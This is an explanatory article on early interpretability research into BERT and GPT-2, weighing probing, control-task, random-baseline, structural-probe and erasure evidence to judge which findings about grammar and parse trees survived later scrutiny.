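# Which early language model interpretability findings survived later scrutiny

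## The claims, the tools and what counts as surviving

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Much of the early work on language models examined Google's BERT, released in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. Over the next few years, researchers published many findings about such models, for instance that particular components track grammar or that particular layers store facts. Other researchers later retested these findings using stricter comparisons, experiments that alter the model's internal values, and other models. Eighteen of the claims now have enough follow-up evidence to judge. How many survived affects how much trust similar claims deserve today, including claims about the safety of AI systems.

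### From text to prediction

BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" can illustrate how they work.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This text has five. A look-up table turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version of BERT. At this stage, the list for "keys" is the same in every sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers of identical design, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

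Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes attention weights that set how much the token draws on each of the others, then uses those weights to mix their contents. After a few layers, the hidden state at "cabinet" can contain information from "keys". The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, expanding its hidden state into a longer list of numbers and shrinking it back. The units of the longer list are called neurons. The smaller BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and nearly 37,000 neurons.

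After the last layer, the model converts a hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", would take "is". The information that "keys" is plural has to reach the position where the model makes the prediction.

BERT and GPT-2 differ in what they predict. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their network to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and had the network recover the originals from the words on both sides. Given "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", BERT can use "table" as well as "keys". In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages to predict each token using only the tokens to its left, which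 makes it suited to writing text.

BERT set records on eleven language tasks, and its makers released both code and trained models, so anyone could study its internals. Anna Rogers, who co-wrote the standard survey of this work, recalls in The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* that the survey's first version covered about 40 papers in February 2020, and that by June there were over a hundred. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 studies and found BERT or its single-language variants in 122 of them, and GPT-2 and its variants in 13. The search terms included "BERT", which skews the count toward it, but the review also gives a convincing explanation. Studying internal values takes more computing power as models grow, and OpenAI stopped releasing its GPT models for inspection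 from GPT-3 on. GPT-2, which was small and open, became the usual subject for later work on next-word models.

### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off hidden states. To find out whether plurals show up in BERT, one collects the hidden states of a few thousand nouns at some layer, labels each noun singular or plural, trains the classifier on part of the collection and scores it on the rest. BERT itself stays as it was. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a linear probe, about the simplest kind:

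p(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here r is the hidden state, θ a list of 768 learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. About three quarters of the studies that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed use probes of some kind. Probe scores are hard to interpret on their own. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering that requires a control baseline, which is the score the same analysis gets where the structure in question is absent.

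Ablation means removing or blanking a component to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Lakretz and colleagues did this in 2019 with an LSTM, an older kind of language model, and found two neurons whose removal made it worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) found the same two neurons among 650 candidates by tracing influence from subject to verb, although the two analyses disagreed on whether each neuron handled only singular or only plural. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list several ways to blank a component: replacing it with zero, an average, random values or values from another input. These methods disturb a model in different ways.

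Activation patching copies hidden values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save the hidden values. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". Finally, they rerun the Colosseum prompt but replace the hidden state at one layer and one token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If the output doesn't change, the information was elsewhere. Researchers repeat this over many layers, tokens and prompt pairs.

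### Two research communities

Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The many names reflect the field's history. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two groups that studied the same models with much the same methods, working largely apart for some years.

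The older group grew out of natural language processing, the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language. Its researchers were analysing neural networks for linguistic structure by 2016, held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and published at the field's regular conferences. They did most of the work on BERT. The younger group started in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the tracing of circuits, small sets of connected components said to carry out one task, from methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. Olah's team, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021. The people who followed often came from outside natural language processing, and many were motivated by concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs,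 forums and chat servers. Some argued against formal publication altogether because they feared it would speed up AI progress.

So each side missed things the other knew. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the younger group, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. They also find the younger community repeating old disputes, especially one about correlation and causation that the older community had already had over probes. This matters for whether individual claims survived, because a weakness known in one literature could go unexamined in the other for years.

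### Four levels of claim

Many disputes of this kind depend on how much is being claimed. There are four kinds of claim, and evidence for one does not establish the next. In the plural noun example, a claim of presence is that someone can read from the hidden state of "keys" that the noun is plural. A claim of use is that the model relies on this information when it favours "are" over "is". A claim of location is that the information is in a named part of the model, such as one attention head. A claim of mechanism describes which parts register the plural, how that information moves through the model, and what turns it into a verb form.

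A probe can recover information from a model's hidden states even if the model never uses it. Lasri and colleagues found that, at every layer of BERT, their probes removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun was singular or plural. But a word like "keys" is visibly plural, so any hidden state that still identifies the word also reveals that it is plural. Lasri and colleagues also cite an argument that, under a weak assumption, hidden states contain as much information as the sentence itself. The layer where a probe scores best isn't necessarily where the model uses the information either. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue planted in the prompt was easiest to recover at layer 3 because the early layers had transformed it least.

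To test use, Lasri and colleagues erased the information. They trained a probe, removed from each hidden state the part that lies along the probe's weights θ, trained a new probe on the remainder, and went on until no linear probe could find number any more. One round of this is

r′ = r − θ(θ · r) / ‖θ‖²

They then let BERT finish its computation and checked how often it still gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy dropped, which is good evidence that BERT uses the encoding. But the drop depended on which encoding they erased. BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and erasing the verb encoding from a noun's hidden state did not reduce accuracy.

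Erasure removes information from a whole hidden state, so it cannot show which component delivers that information. The same experiments narrowed the transfer from noun to verb to somewhere between layers 3 and 8, but cutting attention at any single layer had almost no effect. Stopping the verb's position from attending directly to the noun over a range of layers reduced accuracy by roughly 10%, while stopping every token from doing so reduced it by up to about 40%, so much of the information reached the verb through other words. For GPT-2 small, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, could not strongly implicate any single attention head. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) likewise reports no circuit whose removal did much damage to agreement, possibly because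 several circuits do the same work.

Sometimes a single component has a large effect on whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1b, a research model with public snapshots from throughout its training. They measured an agreement gap G, the average log ratio of the correct verb form's probability to the incorrect form's. To test whether a component was necessary, they replaced its values with averages and measured the share of G that vanished. To test whether it was sufficient, they swapped in its values from a twin sentence ("The key to the cabinet" for "The keys to the cabinet") and measured how far G moved towards the twin's. One attention head, number 7 in layer 13 (counting both from zero), scored 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency. Ferrando and Costa-jussà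 (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, also found one head with the largest effect in a Gemma model from Google.

Even a well-supported finding about which heads perform a task describes one model at one point in its training. Early in Pythia-1b's training, two other heads contributed most to this task, when the model already chose the right verbs 99% of the time. Yao and colleagues also examined ten smaller models, trained the same way but with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). In all ten, the set of three leading heads changed between early and late training.

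Finding which part of a model matters for a behavior does not show what that part computes. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts the heads in its circuit by attention pattern, for example those that attend from the verb's position directly to the subject, but treats these patterns only as a hint about the heads' function. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that assigning a head a role requires a further intervention matched to that role, even when ablating the head hurts performance, restoring it helps and a probe can read the relevant information from it.

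Yao and colleagues come close to a mechanism. In their account, ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals, the layer-13 head carries the signal to the prediction position along a single dimension, and eight later neurons act on the verb, some favoring the correct form and some opposing it. Averaging out all these parts cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a 78% reduction that measures how necessary they are. Swapping in the twin's values moved the gap to −2.29, 83% of the way to the twin's −3.48. Yao and colleagues say the mechanism is incomplete, since a second head and some neurons at "to" also carry number. Their ten neurons treat singular nouns much like words that aren't nouns, as if plural were the marked case and singular the default. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, drew the same conclusion about a much smaller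 Pythia model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as a few active features that people can try to label.

Published claims often blur these levels. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than that evidence. A common slip was to write "the circuit" when an experiment had shown only that one circuit was sufficient and others might be too. This was a pilot study, and its result depends on assigning causal strength to verbs like "encodes", which some writers use loosely.

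### Verdicts and selection

Judging a finding fairly means comparing the later evidence with the original claim, at the level at which the researchers made it. A claim held if it still stands as stated. It was narrowed if only a weaker version stands, whether at a lower level, for fewer models or on a smaller range of text. It failed if later evidence contradicts it and no weaker version stands. It is undecided if the tests conflict or do not fully address it.

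Suppose a 2019 paper had claimed that one attention head in BERT supplies the verb's grammatical number. The claim would have held if removing that head ruined agreement on new sentences and removing comparable heads did not. It would be narrowed if the effect appeared only in short sentences. A probe that failed to find number in the head's output would not refute it. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that a failed test supports only "not established" for the route it examined. A claim fails only if there is evidence against it, such as a control baseline that scores just as well or an intervention whose result contradicts the prediction.

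The eighteen claims date from 2018 to 2022, are widely cited in later papers, and have each been tested since. This selection excludes claims that nobody rechecked, and researchers do not choose what to recheck at random, which affects how well the survival rate for these claims represents early findings in general.

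## Control baselines for probes of grammar

By 2019, researchers had trained probes that read grammatical information from language models with very high accuracy, and two of their findings became standard citations. The first was that a word's hidden state carries its part of speech, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The second, a stronger claim, was that hidden states carry the parse tree of the whole sentence as distances between words. Both findings claim only that the information is present in the hidden states, but even that is easy to get wrong, because a high score can come from the probe's own learning or from the words themselves.

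### A task with random answers

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses an example to explain why a probe's raw accuracy can mislead. A probe that correctly labels "walk" as a verb may have detected a grammatical role that the model computed from the sentence, or it may have learned from its own training examples that hidden states resembling the one for "walk" get the label "verb".

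Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far memory alone can take a probe. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a part-of-speech tag at random and kept it fixed. If the draw makes "walk" an adverb, it is an adverb everywhere in the data. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these random tags. Grammar is no help here. To succeed, the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. The measure they proposed is

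selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of news text that linguists tagged and parsed by hand, with 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags at roughly the frequencies of the real ones. The hidden states came from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT built from LSTMs. On its first layer they got these results, in percent:

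| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, which suggests that many probes of the time were far bigger than necessary. Dropout (switching off units at random during training), the usual way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

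The larger probe also tended to tag singular proper nouns as plural, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", which the treebank tags as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe constructed its distinction between singular and plural proper nouns by combining evidence that a word is part of a name with evidence that it looks plural.

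Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes predict part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), as several earlier studies had also found. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so the word itself may simply be easier to identify there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though learning a language involves a lot of memorising. Control tasks also give each word one fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of words like "love" that makes the real task interesting.

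*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes' accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. If the random task measured only the probe's abilities, the source of the hidden states should not matter. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states. This makes it a good tool for choosing between probes on one set of hidden states, but less straightforward to use for comparing layers or models. Researchers were still using it in 2025, when *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a tagged dataset.

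### Networks that learned nothing

A control task keeps the model and scrambles the labels. One can also keep the labels and scramble the model. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and predicting words, and compared them with LSTMs whose weights they had set at random and never trained. As a further baseline, they gave every word whatever tag it had most often in the probe's training data, which requires no network at all. They also varied how many labelled sentences the probe could learn from. The accuracies, in percent, were:

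| Share of labelled data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, an untrained network scores within about three points of the best trained one, so reporting only the trained network's 97% would greatly overstate what training contributed. With 1% of the labels, the gap is 20 points, and the probe does worse with the untrained network than with no network at all.

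Zhang and Bowman attributed this pattern to memorisation by the probe. An untrained LSTM still combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours, so its hidden states retain some information about the surrounding words. A probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags, but only if it has enough training examples. To test this explanation, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, and probes on the untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. This is good evidence for the original claim, because the trained networks kept less information about which words were nearby and still gave better tags, so their advantage cannot come from giving the probe more to memorise.

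Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for part of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM layer placed over ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Accuracy alone might suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about part of speech.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a BERT with random weights can appear to encode sentiment. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and the standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. In the BERT experiment, the experimenters ran 300 film-review sentences through the model, averaged the hidden states of each sentence, and tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated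 with whether the review was positive or negative. Quite a few correlations were significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

A standard statistical correction removes the scattered correlations. At a threshold of 0.05, one in twenty tests on pure noise appears significant by chance, so 600 such tests would yield about 30 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The salmon researchers had not applied such a correction.

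It does not help with a probe whose score is far above chance but no higher than a random network would give. There the signal is real. A review containing "awful" is probably negative, and random layers do not entirely erase which words a review contains. What is wrong is the inference from the signal to something BERT has learned. (A baseline computed from the text alone can expose the same mistake.)

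The fix that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to repeat the whole analysis on many random networks and ask how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks, and k is the number whose probes score at least as high as the trained model's. With B = 100, the lowest possible p is about 0.01. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. On part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

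The result measures how much BERT's training adds, which for part of speech is less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The other layers of BERT can still contain part-of-speech information. As the paper notes, much of it is already available in the vectors that enter the first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers. The experiments were also small, with 1,000 sentences for sentiment and 500 for part of speech, so a failure to reach significance is weak evidence by itself.

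### Does presence mean anything?

Pimentel and colleagues had a more basic objection to this whole line of work, which is that a presence claim may be true of every model. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label, such as a part of speech, and R the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the hidden state, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. BERT computes R from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, and no fixed procedure can add information about T that S lacked:

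I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

With hundreds of real-valued numbers per word, it is safe to assume that no two sentences ever produce exactly the same hidden states. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its hidden states, so no information is lost either, and the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This follows without any experiment and doesn't depend on what BERT learned.

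It also follows that there is no real difference between a probe that finds the parts of speech and a probe that learns to work them out. Hewitt and Liang's worry then no longer applies, and researchers should always use the most powerful probe available, since it gives the closest estimate of the information.

Pimentel and colleagues then ran the measurement anyway, using deep probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. FastText reduces it to 0.39 and BERT to 0.23, so BERT's advantage is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. At identifying the grammatical relation between two linked words, where context matters more, BERT led in all eleven, by at most 12%.

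BERT scored 0.13 bits below fastText on part of speech in Turkish. According to the theory, this is impossible, because a hidden state that identifies the word must contain all the information in the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the shortfall to limited data, which kept the probes from learning to extract everything the hidden states contained.

The usual reply is that probing should measure how easily a probe can extract the information. A compressed file holds everything in the original text, but the verbs are hard to identify from its bytes. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work can be read this way, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

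One definition came from Elena Voita and Ivan Titov in the same year. Their method, description-length probing, counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version the labels go out in batches. The receiver trains a probe on the batches so far and uses it to predict the next one, and the sender pays for whatever the probe gets wrong:

L = Σ −log₂ p(labels in batch k | probe trained on the earlier batches)

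If a probe can learn the task from a few examples, the total code length is short. With hidden states like those of the untrained LSTM, the probe needs many labels before it does well, so the early batches add a lot to the total. The measure thus captures in one number the effect Zhang and Bowman saw when they reduced the training data.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a more recent argument for keeping probes simple. It proves that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under standard conditions an invertible linear map plus a shift turns the final hidden states of one into those of the other, though the states may look quite different. A family of probes should not find a property in one of these models and miss it in the other. Among probe families of limited size, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement, and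 linear probes are the degree-one case.

The proof applies to the final layer, but most grammar probing is done on middle layers. It also doesn't show that linear probes are always enough. On a task that required comparing two tokens for agreement, quadratic probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of how well scores separate two classes.

On this evidence, the claim that hidden states carry part of speech held up. Linear probes can recover it, and with few labelled examples they recover it better from trained networks than from untrained ones. The result is less impressive than a score of 97% suggests, because choosing each English word's most frequent tag is already right about 90% of the time.

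### Parse trees as distances

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The old keys rust quickly", "The" and "old" both attach to "keys", and "keys" and "quickly" both attach to "rust". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "The" and "old" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree, while "The" and "quickly" are three links apart.

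Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in hidden states. Their structural probe is a single matrix B, which projects each word's hidden state h into a new space. The squared distance between two projected words should equal the number of steps between them:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ steps between words i and j

They trained B on parsed sentences to minimize the average gap between the two sides, using the same B for every sentence.

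For the example sentence, a perfect projection could look like this:

| Word | Projected vector |
|---|---|
| keys | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| old | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| rust | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| quickly | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Subtracting "quickly" from "The" gives (1, 0, −1, −1), and the squares add up to 3, the number of steps between the two words. For "The" and "old", the difference is (1, −1, 0, 0), and the squares add up to 2. The sum equals the number of steps for all ten pairs. The distance has to be squared because each link in the tree has its own dimension, so every step adds exactly 1 to the sum of squares. The ordinary distance from "The" to "quickly" would be √3, or about 1.73.

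Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by linking the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance, then counting how many links matched the real tree, ignoring direction. On the best layer of the larger BERT, 82.5% matched. Joining each word to the next one gets 48.9%, and it gets three of the four links in the example sentence, so a raw percentage means little here. The strongest baseline, an untrained LSTM layer over ELMo's word vectors, reached 59.8%. BERT beat it by almost 23 points, far more than training added for part of speech when labels were plentiful. Increasing the size of the projection beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024, brought no further gain.

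Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the geometry of these models. The method leaves the probe little capacity to learn parsing itself, and BERT was trained without parse trees. But the probe was trained on thousands of them, and the baselines did not show which properties of a sentence it relied on.

Control tasks are not much use for testing the structural probe. Hewitt and Liang made one for a related task, predicting which word each word attaches to. They randomly assigned each distinct word a rule: always attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random rules, so its selectivity, the first score minus the second, was below zero. But White, Pimentel and colleagues observe in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) that such controls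 assign behaviour to individual words, while a tree is a property of the whole sentence. The structural probe therefore had to be tested on different sentences instead of with a control task.

### Nonsense words and nearby nouns

A probe might link "keys" to "rust" because the words are related in meaning, without using grammar. To test for this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the nouns, verbs and other content words in their test sentences with invented words that had the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", while keeping the parse trees the same. They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and altered sentences. A probe that responded only to grammar should have done equally well on both.

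"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested probes trained on normal text on sentences that kept their grammar but had made-up words in place of meaningful ones. It used two probes on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, and every combination did worse on the nonsense sentences. The first probe had the same form as Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, but was trained to predict which words are linked in the parse tree instead of the distances between them. Its score fell by 15.4 points on average, although BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of the best baseline. The second was the structural probe itself, scored by how well its distances ranked pairs of words. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for the sentence's length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53%, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored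 0.580, just under the 0.584 that comes from joining each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell showed that scores on ordinary text overstate how much pure grammar the probes detect, but they did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, so they had learned to use cues from meaning. Probes trained on nonsense sentences might have found more syntax, but there were too few invented words to train them. The invented words were also new to the models, so the test did more to the input than remove its meaning.

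They also pointed out how simple the target is. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of the kind these probes predict. Adding the direction of each link and its grammatical label, as linguists normally do, raises the number to over a billion.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, repeated the probing on the larger BERT and two newer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. They measured which links the probes got wrong and found that a word's predictability in context made little difference. This is slightly at odds with the nonsense-word results, though unexpected words, unlike invented ones, still have meanings.

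The probe was much less accurate when linked words were farther apart. In simple sentences with adverbs inserted between subject and verb, a separation of three words lowered its accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The probe also did poorly on links deep inside the tree, and at a depth of ten, training it gave no improvement over measuring distances between the raw hidden states.

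In "The keys to the cabinet are big", an example from Diego-Simón and colleagues, the probe tends to attach "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", which makes the tree wrong. They mention several possible causes, including the probe's training data, in which most links connect adjacent words. The error was somewhat less common with BERT, perhaps because it uses context from both directions. Language models usually choose the correct verb in such sentences, so either they do it without the distances that the probe measures, or they encode the structure in a form that the probe captures badly.

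Even so, the probes recovered links far more accurately than the raw hidden states or a word-order baseline. This held for two models from 2023, so the original result is unlikely to have been a quirk of BERT or ELMo.

White and colleagues also tested the "linear" part of the claim by replacing the straight-line distance with a curved one that has the same number of adjustable values. On multilingual BERT, the curved version found more correct links in all six languages, with English rising from 58.0% to 62.8% and Tamil from 48.5% to 57.0%. It was no better overall at ranking the distances between all pairs of words, beating the linear probe in only three languages. So a linear projection captures a good part of the structure, but probably not all of it.

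The claim that hidden states encode whole parse trees was therefore narrowed. In several models, a linear projection of the hidden states approximates the distances in a parse tree much more closely than untrained networks or word order can explain. The approximation is best for short links in ordinary sentences, and it draws partly on the words' meanings.

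## Removing or changing the information that probes find

Early probing studies often treated a successful probe as evidence about how a model works. If a probe could predict the tense of a sentence from a model's hidden states, it seemed natural to conclude that the model used tense. Control baselines cannot test that conclusion, because they only help to establish that the information is present. A narrower claim from the same years is that language models carry an internal signal for whether a subject is singular or plural, and that this signal drives the choice between "is" and "are". To test either claim, researchers had to change the task a model learns or its hidden states.

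### Properties a task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed models for a property that was useless for the task they were trained on. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the sentence pairs in the MultiNLI dataset whose main verbs are both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose an answer. They trained some LSTMs on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of the full dataset, then probed both for tense.

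For one typical design, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy on the model that never needed it and 82.9% on the other model, where guessing gets 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%). Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, and whether tense varied in the task still made little difference.

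Ravichander and colleagues also created a task with strings of the letters a and b, where the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance.

None of these models was a transformer, and grammar helps in many more ways with BERT's training task, predicting words, than with theirs. The experiments therefore don't establish whether or how BERT uses the properties that probes find in it, but they show that a probe can succeed on a property that is no use to the model.

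### Erasing a property from BERT

Finding out which properties BERT uses requires a way to remove them from its hidden states. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, mainly for fairness purposes such as keeping a classifier from using a person's gender. Lasri and colleagues used it to erase grammatical number from BERT. They trained a linear probe, projected out its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

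One round is easy to work through if hidden states have two numbers instead of 768. Suppose the probe's weights are θ = (1, 1), and a positive sum means plural:

| Word | Hidden state r | Probe's sum θ · r | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
| key | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| cabinets | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| cabinet | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

The singular and plural of each noun now have the same hidden state, while the two nouns remain distinct. On a graph, all four points have moved onto the probe's nullspace, the line where the probe's sum is zero.

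With real data, one round of removal is rarely enough because many directions carry some of the information. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender associations from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so the method removes only the information that a linear probe can detect.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the method to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed six properties, one at a time, from the hidden states of the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. With the target word blanked out, BERT was right 57.0% of the time before removal on the text for the first three properties, and 57.7% on the text for the others. The results, in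 percent apart from the number of directions, were:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
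| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from BERT lowered its accuracy by almost 24 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 3. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

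Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point. When the target word was visible in the input, removal improved accuracy slightly. In that setting, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties was close to zero (absolute value about 0.09, p = 0.87), but six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation. The accuracy losses are also hard to compare, because removing a property with more labels removes more directions.

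The first row of the table is an extreme case of this problem. Elazar and colleagues removed 41 directions in each of 20 rounds, 820 in all, but BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions. This left no information in the hidden states, so it isn't surprising that removing random directions did just as much damage. The result isn't evidence for or against BERT using grammatical relations.

### Collateral damage

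A drop in accuracy is evidence that the model used the removed information only if the removal leaves everything else the model needs intact. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removal often damages other information the model needs. A probe for one property tends to put some weight on other features that correlate with it, even if the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. This is because common training methods maximize the margin between the two groups, and relying a little on a correlated feature can widen that margin.

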